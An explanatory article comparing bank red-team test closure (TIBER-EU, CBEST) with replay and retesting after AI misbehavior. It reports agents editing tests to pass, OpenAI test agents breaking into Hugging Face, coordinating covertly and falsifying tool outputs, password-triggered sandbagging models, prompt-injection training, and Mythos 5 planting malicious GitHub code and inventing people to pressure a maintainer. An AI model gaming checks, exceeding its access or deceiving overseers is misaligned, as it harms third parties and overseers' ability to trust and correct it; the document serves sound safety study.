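# Replay, purple-teaming, remediation and retesting after misaligned AI behavior is found

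## How threat-led tests of banks are closed

Replay, purple-teaming, remediation and retesting follow the attack in a security test. In a replay, attackers and defenders go back through the test step by step. In purple-teaming, they work together openly and try variations on the test (the name mixes the "red" of the attacking team with the "blue" of the defenders). Remediation fixes the weaknesses found, and a retest checks whether the fixes work. Financial regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom have made most of this a formal closing phase for simulated cyberattacks on banks. AI developers face similar work when a test or an incident shows that a model acted against their intentions, though how much of the bank procedure applies to them depends on its details.

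The bank exercises are called threat-led penetration tests. They imitate a whole attack on a particular bank by the kind of attacker it has reason to fear, whereas an ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. First, a specialist firm called the threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, then proposes scenarios. Testers carry out the scenarios against the bank's live systems, targeting its people and procedures as well as its software. Under the EU rules, they run at least three scenarios over at least 12 weeks, aiming for agreed objectives known as flags. If they get stuck, the few insiders who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still test the later stages of the attack.

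### The three frameworks and their legal status

TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming) is the European framework for such tests. The European Central Bank (ECB) developed it with the EU's national central banks and published it in May 2018. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* lists twenty countries that have adopted it. The current version, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), is a January 2025 revision. National authorities choose whether to adopt the framework, but those that do must keep its mandatory parts.

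The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding EU regulation that has applied since 17 January 2025, requires certain financial institutions to undergo a threat-led test, normally at least every three years. The European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (regulatory technical standards, 2025), published as Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, sets out the details. It covers systemically important banks, central counterparties, large payment institutions and some insurers, among others. Authorities can exempt an institution whose risk doesn't justify a test.

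The regulation is based on TIBER-EU, so the two mostly match. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which is for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, the law sets out what a test has to achieve and TIBER-EU explains how to run one. Where they differ, the law takes precedence. A large bank can still volunteer for an extra TIBER test, but the ECB won't count it towards the bank's DORA obligation.

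CBEST is the British counterpart. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have used it since 2014 in supervising banks and financial market infrastructure. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, now in its 2024 edition, is a guide and not a statute, but the regulators lead the process and can request a test as part of their supervisory cycle. A firm can also ask for one. After an incident, the regulator can request a CBEST to support and validate the repair work, which is probably the closest thing to a retest in any of the three frameworks.

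The Maltese financial regulator has compared TIBER-EU with four frameworks from outside the EU. In MFSA's *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), CBEST and a Canadian scheme come out as the closest matches. The comparison is about whether testers' experience under one framework is relevant to another, and the MFSA is explicit that it doesn't make them legally equivalent. (It also gives 18 June 2025 as the day Regulation 2025/1190 entered into force. That was the day of publication. Article 17, in the official text on EUR-Lex, puts entry into force on the twentieth day after publication, which was 8 July.)

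Neither TIBER-EU nor CBEST gives a pass or a fail. The product is a set of findings and a plan for dealing with them.

### Who takes part

The red team is the group of testers who play the attacker. For the large banks under direct ECB supervision, these testers must come from outside the bank. Other institutions can sometimes use their own staff, with the authority's approval.

The blue team is everyone who defends the bank's systems, including staff at its suppliers, without knowing that a test is under way. They aren't told because, as the European Commission explains in the regulation's recitals, they would probably be more alert than on a normal day, which would change the result.

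The control team, a small group of insiders who know about the test, sits between the two sides. They manage the test, take responsibility for its risks on the bank's behalf, and can halt it if live systems are in danger. They also need to know when the blue team notices something, because a blue team that believes it is under real attack may start calling outside agencies. The control team then has to contain the escalation without revealing the test. In CBEST, the equivalent is called the control group.

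The test manager, an official of the authority, checks that the bank follows the rules, approves the main documents and can invalidate the test, for instance if its secrecy fails. The test manager isn't accountable for the results or for the bank's repair plans. Supervisors oversee the bank from year to year, whether or not a test is running. The EU rules encourage authorities to keep the two roles separate during a test, partly to protect confidentiality and partly to make the test a learning experience for the bank. CBEST separates the roles less, since the regulator's team includes both supervisors and cyber specialists.

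### The TIBER-EU closure timetable

Closure begins when active testing ends and the head of the control team tells the blue team that a test took place. Most later deadlines run from either the end of active testing or the day the authority gives notice that it has assessed both teams' reports.

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red team test report | Testers | 4 weeks after active testing ends |
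| Blue team test report | Blue team | 10 weeks after active testing ends |
| Replay | Testers and blue team | 10 weeks after active testing ends |
| Purple-teaming | Testers, blue team and control team | 10 weeks after active testing ends |
| Assessment of the two reports | Test manager, for the authority | None fixed |
| Feedback on the process | Everyone involved (optional for the test manager) | After purple-teaming, and before the authority approves the final documents |
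| Test summary report and remediation plan | The bank | 8 weeks after the authority's notice |
| Attestation | The authority | After it has approved the summary report and the plan |

The red team writes its report first, describing what it did, which flags it reached and what weaknesses it used. The blue team then goes through its own logs and writes a report that maps what it detected against the red team's account. If the red team's report is late, the blue team has less time for its own.

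The blue team probably has to finish most of its report a week or two before the ten-week limit, because the replay and the purple-teaming have to fit inside the same ten weeks. The recitals of Regulation 2025/1190 call for both reports to reach all participants before the replay, and the ECB likewise recommends waiting until the blue team's report has reached "a substantial form". If the testers take their full four weeks, the blue team probably has four or five weeks to write most of its report, rather than six.

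The general framework and the ECB's guide for large banks differ on when the authority's test manager assesses the reports. In the general framework, the assessment follows the replay and purple-teaming, as a separate second part of the closure phase. In the ECB's guide, it comes before the two teams meet, which leaves a large bank even less spare time.

After the authority's notice, the bank has eight weeks to deliver a summary of the test and a remediation plan that covers each finding, its root cause and the proposed repair. The fixed periods total 18 weeks, plus however long the assessment takes. During this time the participants also exchange what TIBER-EU calls 360° feedback, on how well the test itself went, not on the bank's weaknesses.

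The last step is the attestation, in which the authority confirms that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other countries can recognise it instead of ordering their own. The authority issues the attestation after approving the plan, which gives only expected completion dates for the repairs. A bank can therefore hold an attestation while some of the weaknesses are still open. The timetable also sets aside no time for the testers to attack the repaired systems again. Supervisors may follow up on the plan, and the next full test is normally three years away. The ECB describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

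### Closure in CBEST

CBEST includes much of the same work as TIBER-EU, but some of what TIBER-EU puts in its closure phase happens in CBEST's testing phase.

The testers generally deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. They also interview the firm's security operations and incident response staff to assess how well the firm detected and responded to the simulated attacks. The regulator then arranges a review workshop with the control group, the testers and the threat intelligence provider. At the workshop, the testers show how far they got in each scenario. Because real attackers aren't limited to 14 weeks, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have done with more time.

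This workshop serves part of the purpose of the TIBER-EU replay, but different people attend. In a TIBER-EU replay, the blue team meets the people who attacked it. The Bank of England doesn't name the defenders among the review workshop's participants, and their account comes from the earlier interviews. CBEST's list of stages also has no separate purple-teaming exercise.

CBEST's closure phase consists of remediation, debrief and supervision. The control group drafts a remediation plan on the regulator's template and discusses it with the regulator at a workshop, and the firm then revises it. At the debrief, the testers and the threat intelligence provider tell the regulator how the process went. The guide allows roughly four weeks for closure, and the whole project takes 9 to 12 months on average.

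Supervision then runs much longer, often six to twelve months or more. The regulator tracks the repairs, and the firm has to confirm officially when it has closed each one. "Closure" can therefore mean either the end phase of the test or the decision that a single finding needs no further action. TIBER-EU closes the test with the attestation and leaves the closure of individual findings to whatever follow-up the authorities arrange. CBEST tracks individual repairs as part of its process.

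### Misaligned behavior in AI models

In this comparison, an AI model means a large neural network of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Its behavior depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts.

*Misaligned behavior* is conduct by a model that goes against what its developer or user intends, for reasons beyond a lack of ability. An example is a model that could attempt a hard programming task but instead alters the grading script so that any answer passes. Getting the task wrong wouldn't by itself count as misaligned. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported cheating in every one of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and has studied how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against its user's intentions.

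*Propensity* is how likely a model is to behave in a given way across the situations it may encounter. A single transcript of cheating is evidence of a propensity but doesn't show its size. The model might cheat in half of all coding tasks, or only when the task is impossible and the prompt mentions a deadline. Most bank findings can be checked more directly. If a server accepts an old password, an engineer can change the setting and then inspect it. Nobody can yet reliably read a propensity off a model's weights, so testers have to estimate it from the model's behavior in the situations they thought to try.

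*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards, which changes its weights. A developer who finds misaligned behavior can fine-tune the model on examples of better conduct, but it is hard to tell whether this removes the propensity for the behavior or only stops it from showing.

Researchers study that question partly with *model organisms*, which are AI models deliberately trained to have a known fault. The term comes from biology, where it means species such as fruit flies that laboratories use to study processes found in many other species. Because researchers know what the fault is and what triggers it, they can check whether it is still there after an attempted fix. Nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model. But a planted fault may respond to a fix differently from one that arose by itself in training.

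### Which role goes to whom

AI developers already use the term "red-teaming". *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, defines it as creating scenarios that induce unaligned outputs or actions and testing systems in them. But no one appears to have published a proposal to apply TIBER-EU or CBEST to a model's misaligned behavior.

The existing work is more general. The subtitle of *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents AI red-teaming as a domain-specific evolution of cyber red-teaming. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes a comparison of the two fields, which found the red-teaming of generative AI fragmented and lacking in standard methods. The comparison recommends structured stages like those in cybersecurity, and better communication between red teams and the people who own and defend the system, so that findings lead to repairs. This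 is the idea behind a closure phase, but without the roles and deadlines. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also draws on cybersecurity. It argues that current practice looks for flaws in individual models and neglects the wider system of users, software and institutions around them, and it calls for teams with a mix of skills to test both.

The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury also addressed advanced AI in a joint statement of May 2026, which advises firms to consider automated defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. That advice concerns attackers who use AI, which is a different problem from a model with a bad propensity of its own.

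The role-by-role comparison in this table is therefore an analogy, and no regulator or developer has endorsed it.

| In a bank test | When the finding is about a model |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker whom the testers imitate | The model under test, if it has the propensity in question |
| Red team | Evaluators who build scenarios and look for the behavior |
| Blue team | The developer's training, monitoring and security staff |
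| Control team | The few people at the developer who know about the test and can stop it |
| Test manager | No settled counterpart; an outside evaluator could do part of the job |
| Supervisor | No settled counterpart; a public authority, where one has the power |

The first row is the hardest to compare. In a bank test the attacker is usually an outsider, played by hired testers. But CBEST scenarios also cover malicious insiders, and the testers may get a realistic staff account to simulate one. An AI agent that works inside its developer's own systems, with access to code and data, is rather like that insider. However, the tester who plays the insider is a contracted professional who stops at the end of the test, explains what they did and helps with the repairs. In a misalignment test the model may itself be the adversary, and no one can assume that its account of what it did is complete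 or true.

The bank keeps the test secret from its blue team, whereas a misalignment test should mainly go unrecognised by the model, for much the same reason the Commission gives for not telling bank staff. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how it behaves. A developer who wants to know whether its own monitoring works might also need to keep the test secret from its monitoring staff.

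Those are two different tests. One checks whether the developer's defences would catch a misbehaving model, which is close to what a bank test does. The other checks whether the model would misbehave in the first place. Banks don't need an equivalent of the second test because they already know that some people want to rob them.

This difference also affects repairs. A bank's remediation plan changes the bank but not the criminals, and the bank judges a repair by whether it would stop them. An AI developer can make similar repairs, such as restricting what a model can access or monitoring it more closely. But the developer is trying to change the attacker when it fine-tunes the model. TIBER-EU and CBEST give no guidance on judging whether such a change has worked, because no bank has had to make one.

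## Replay of a test or incident

In a TIBER-EU replay, the testers and the blue team go through each scenario step by step, using a timeline they have agreed on. The control team and, if possible, the test manager also attend. The ECB's agenda covers how the attack moved from stage to stage, what else the testers could have achieved with more time and resources, what might fix the weaknesses, and the blue team's questions.

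The meeting depends on the two teams' reports. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the testers describe the attack paths that worked and those that failed, and supply a timeline with enough log detail for the blue team to match it against its own records. They include evidence such as time-stamped log files and screenshots. They also list anything they may have left behind, such as tools on a compromised machine, so that the bank can remove it. Finally, they estimate how skilled a real attacker would have needed to be. Testers imitating a hostile state may find that a moderately skilled criminal with existing tools could have got just as far.

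Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the blue team backs up each detection with log entries and explains why it missed the other steps of the attack. The ECB suggests searching all the logs again for the missed steps. Sometimes the attack is in the logs, but nobody noticed because the system wasn't connected to the bank's monitoring. That problem needs a different fix from the one for a system that kept no logs.

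Each side also writes its own root cause analysis. The testers' version is explicitly provisional and meant to give the blue team something to respond to. The blue team can accept a finding, add to it or reject it, but it must justify any rejection and discuss it with the testers at the replay.

Unlike a hired tester, a model may not cooperate with the investigators. But it may leave a more detailed record than any human attacker, often including its written reasoning. Investigators can also restart it from the same point, which a bank can't do with a real attacker.

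### Three kinds of replay for a model

"Replay" can therefore mean three different things when the finding is about a model. Investigators can read the record together, as in a bank. They can run the model many times from the same starting point, to estimate how often the behavior occurs. Or they can run it many times with one element changed, to find out what causes the behavior. (Developers also rerun real user traffic on a repaired model, but that is a form of retest.)

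In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent (a model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a command line) to make a program pass all its tests by five o'clock. One test is faulty, and no correct program could pass it. The agent edits the test file so that the test passes, then reports success.

The investigators first read the record of the run. The agent tried eleven legitimate changes, concluded that the test couldn't pass, and then opened the test file. The company's monitoring logged the agent's edit to that file but raised no alert. From this the investigators learn what happened and where a defence could have stopped it, but not whether the agent would do it again. The agent mentioned the deadline in its written reasoning, but they can't tell whether the deadline made any difference.

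They run the agent 200 times from the same starting point, and it edits the test in 24 runs, or 12% (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 17%). So the behavior in the original run recurs, but it isn't typical of the agent. The figure holds only for this task, prompt and set of tools, and it doesn't explain why the agent edits the test.

*Changing one element.* The investigators delete the deadline from the prompt, and the agent edits the test in 22 of 200 runs. The deadline probably isn't the main cause, although samples of this size can't rule out an effect of several percentage points. Next they restore the deadline and correct the impossible test, and the agent edits it in 1 of 200 runs. In this setting, the impossible test accounts for nearly all of the behavior. The investigators still don't know why this model cheats when given an impossible test, when another model might report the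 problem. Correcting the test also leaves the agent's tendency to cheat in place, and the agent will come across other impossible tasks.

A single rerun gives little information about how often an agent cheats. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random. A different draw early in a long task can lead the agent to open a different file, which may change the rest of the run. If the agent cheats in 12% of runs, one rerun has an 88% chance of being clean, and ten reruns have a 28% chance of all being clean. More generally, if it cheats with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A rerun in which the agent cheats is more informative because it makes a very low rate unlikely, but it can't show whether the rate is 12%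 or 60%.

Investigators can also switch off the randomness, so that the software always picks the most likely token. But they then study only one path through the task, perhaps one that users seldom see.

### What investigators need to have kept

Good logs are enough for reading the record, but rerunning the model requires everything in this table, because any item that differs from the original could change the result.

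| What to keep | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The exact version of the model | A later version may behave differently under the same product name |
| Sampling settings and limits on the length of the run | They affect how varied the outputs are and how long the model keeps trying |
| All prompts, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) | A single sentence can change how often the behavior occurs |
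| The tools, and the software that connects the model to them (the harness) | They determine what the model can do and what it sees as a result |
| The state of the environment, including files, network responses and messages from other agents | The behavior may depend on something the model found there |
| Full logs of reasoning, actions and outputs, with times, stored where the model can't alter them | Investigators need them to establish what happened, and to pick a point to restart from |

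The environment is probably the hardest of these to preserve. Websites change, and when many agents work in the same place, each agent's messages are part of the others' environment.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit one specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack succeeded. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

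OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days over three visits. They replayed the incident by reading its record. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission.

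For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the selection was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the activity, and then supplied a much broader set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author.

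The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators built their own timeline. They started with the moments when an agent had looked up the time, then estimated when the other actions took place. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

#### Scale and motive

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

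Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI hadn't included that check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and seems to have been meant mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

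The evidence on motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could assign an agent several motives, and it marked 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. An agent might want old records for the answers in them, or to see how the scorer treated earlier attempts.

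#### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, a little over 7%, contained tool outputs that agents had falsified. That figure counts every transcript with any falsification, so the falsified share of the whole record is much smaller. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they couldn't rule it out because successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript.

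The investigators found the falsified outputs only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the report would probably have treated the transcripts as accurate.

The investigators could partly check an agent's transcript by comparing it with what the agent had posted on the message board. But the agents could also write to the board, and before OpenAI made the copy, some had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way. In a bank, the blue team's logs are a more independent check on the testers' account.

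#### Limits on access and redaction

OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions and a period ending on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. They excluded the questions of how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. Before the investigation, METR had published a list of what such an inquiry should cover. According to The Decoder, the list included tracing the behavior to particular training runs and asking whether the countermeasures would address the root causes.

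OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, so the investigators paraphrased the rest, and it removed some details of their methods. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

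The most serious limit on a replay was that the research model was unavailable. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out reruns on the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so someone could still run the experiments later with its permission.

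The ECB's question about more time and resources also went unanswered. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know why. Nobody knows how much further those agents would have gone. The agreement also left out METR's question about whether they would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances.

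#### What 533 agents can say about one

The incident gives some idea of how consistent the behavior was. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Wijk and colleagues also found an agent that recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part. If investigators had seen only that agent, they might have concluded that the model was safe.

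However, the 90% figure doesn't estimate what one agent would do alone, because the agents read one another's messages, took assignments from one another and sometimes pressured one another. Statistically, the result is closer to one run of a large group than to 533 independent runs. Someone would have to run a single agent many times without the board to learn how it behaves alone, and run the whole group again to learn how much the group's behavior varies.

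### What a model's stated reasons are worth

The investigators could read each agent's *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes to itself as it works. This evidence is worth taking seriously because it explains otherwise puzzling conduct, such as why agents that already had their flags kept working for days. It is also often incriminating. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then carried on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it", which a model writing for a human audience would probably have left out.

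The reason an agent gives may still not be the cause of its behavior. That agent gave two, and investigators could test the first by giving it a solvable task and the second by removing the other agents, much as they would change the deadline in the invented example. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the first reason some support. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. (ExploitGym's developers estimate that only roughly 30–40% of the unsolved tasks are impossible.) The influence of other agents remains untested.

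A model can also be mistaken about what happened. The agent that started the main message board later reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that they had followed its example. Another agent lost part of its memory when its working environment reset, and then found messages it didn't remember sending. If someone had interviewed these agents afterwards, the first would probably have given a wrong answer and the second no answer. Reasoning written at the time, which investigators can compare with the agent's actions, is better evidence than an explanation given later.

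Drawing conclusions from what the reasoning leaves out is harder. Wijk and colleagues found that agents rarely wrote about evading detection by humans, as opposed to automated checks, and that the clearest examples were fairly weak. But most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, often running to millions of tokens, so the search depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

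GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have. Investigators wouldn't normally rely on a participant to summarise the logs, but here the alternative was to leave most of the record unread. Using another developer's model for part of the work and comparing the results might have reduced the risk.

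### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its report on the same day the outside investigators published theirs. Much of OpenAI's report resembles the blue team's report in a bank test, because it covers what OpenAI's staff detected and missed.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had made the service unavailable, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after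 Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI therefore had evidence of the earlier activity well before the attack, and the failure was mostly in how people interpreted it.

The report also shows why the ECB wants testers to list what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had stored, and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI also examined the model's history, which the outside investigators' agreement excluded, by reviewing millions of past training and evaluation runs. In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. The first message one agent left for others dates from 12 May, about two months before the attack. This training is a plausible origin of the behavior, but the rise in probing doesn't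 by itself show which rewards caused it, and no outside investigator has confirmed OpenAI's analysis.

Two further experiments are replays of a sort. In the first, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested. It had stopped running the research model by 25 July, so the result may well come from a different model.

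In the second experiment, OpenAI gave recorded runs from the incident to the automatic reviewer that it offers to customers. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is a useful check on a defence, much as a bank could run a new detection rule over old logs. But these agents regularly looked for another route when one was blocked, and only a live rerun could show whether they would have found one.

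The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer was the stronger motive. The difference affects the repair, because hiding the answers better would help against an agent looking for answers but might do little about one trying to deceive the scorer.

The two reports also differ on tampering, and this is harder to explain. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside investigators found falsified outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate record, or if OpenAI's review missed those cases, but neither report settles the matter. In a bank, the two teams would have to discuss such a disagreement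 at the replay. OpenAI had commented on drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't challenge its statement.

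## Purple-teaming after the test

After the replay, the two teams in a bank test explore together what might have happened if either side had acted differently. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), this can range from a tabletop discussion to a new attack on the bank's systems while the defenders watch.

### The two variants in TIBER-EU

The ECB uses the name for two exercises at different points in a test.

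*Limited purple-teaming* is a last resort, used while the attack is still going on, for a test that can't continue safely or secretly. The blue team may have detected the testers so clearly that no cover story would convince it, may have called the police, or may be about to shut down a critical system to stop what it thinks is a real intruder. The head of the control team first suspends the test. The test can then resume with the blue team informed, but only if the test manager agrees and there is no other way to continue. Sometimes a pause is enough, though the ECB lists reusing an already detected attack route after a pause as a common mistake.

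The informed blue team can take part in several ways. In "catch-and-release", it reports suspicious activity to the testers, and if they confirm that the activity was theirs, it unblocks them so that the attack can continue. In a war game, it also knows which flags the testers are after and tries to keep them out. In a collaborative proof of concept, the two teams gather evidence that a risky attack step would work, for example by trying part of it with dummy data on a test system. The bank still learns something from all of these, but it can no longer learn how its defenders respond when they don't know about the test.

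The *closure exercise* is now a standard part of every test. In 2022, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* described it as "optional but highly recommended", although some countries had already made it mandatory.

The two teams choose the topics together. They can return to a weakness the testers found or look at something the testers never got to. They can discuss what other steps the testers could have taken and how the blue team might have responded, work through alternative scenarios, build a proof of concept, or practise keeping the business running after an attack. They can also discuss the planned fixes, which is useful because the testers have just spent months looking for ways around the bank's defences. The exercise takes three main forms, which the teams can combine.

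| Form | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop discussion of an alternative scenario | The teams talk it through without touching the systems, so managers can join in | Restoring services after a successful ransomware attack |
| Re-exploration of a planned scenario on live systems | The testers repeat an attack step by step while the blue team reports what it sees | An action that appeared in the logs but that nobody recognised as malicious |
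| Exploration of an alternative scenario on live systems | The teams try an attack that the test didn't include | The same attack in a remote desktop environment instead of on a company laptop |

### Adversarial training and auditing games

Some machine learning researchers use "purple-teaming" for a process that needs no meeting, in which one model generates attacks and the developer fine-tunes another model on the attacks that worked. Security researchers would call the second step adversarial training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way in the context of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads while doing a job for someone else. In the ECB's terms, this process is closer to remediation, since it changes the model whether or not anyone understands the weakness.

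The loop can also produce many successful attacks but a poor repair. He and colleagues compared two automated attackers against the same small model. One succeeded in about 69% of its attempts during training and the other in about 33%. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each attacker's successes and tested both copies against three new kinds of attack. The strongest attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on the more successful attacker's output, and 27.5% of the time against the other copy. He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it tends to reword that trick instead of trying a different one.

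*Auditing games* also use the names "red team" and "blue team", but keep the two teams apart. The red team trains a fault into a model, and the blue team tries to find it without being told what it is. The blue team has the same job as the evaluators in an ordinary misalignment test. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025, the fault was a hidden objective.

That game inspired one at AISI about *sandbagging*, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had a red team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar imitated a weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its "password" was an indentation of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the description of its tools. The other three models were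 benign, but the red team could give them habits that looked suspicious, such as switching languages mid-answer. Marks and colleagues hadn't used decoys of this kind.

The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase. It read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and judged only Cedar, which was not benign, fit for deployment.

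In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the team now recognised it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one of the benign models. But it dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak, and finished with two out of five models classified correctly. It had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, and training on other tasks had not changed Oak's hacking score.

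After the game, the two teams worked together, which is roughly what the ECB means by purple-teaming. They found that one correct demonstration of a hacking challenge would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to reveal that it was underperforming. The password raises the score by only 13 points, so the size of the jump is a poor guide to how much Oak was underperforming. The teams also tried several methods that the blue team hadn't used, but found no strong evidence that any of them would have won the game.

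Taylor and colleagues are cautious about these later results because a method that works when everyone knows which models are sandbagging might not help people who don't know. The same blue team also can't repeat the game, because it now knows which models were sandbagging. The trial and final games used ten models in total and a single blue team, so the results are better evidence of how detection can fail than of how often it does.

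### A joint session on a misalignment finding

A realistic scenario for such a session comes from a test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks for hacking exercises, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity to see what the models could do. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, after its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The attack didn't succeed.

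AISI and Anthropic have both rerun parts of the incident. Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the transcript, and it began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0–13% of runs under similar conditions.

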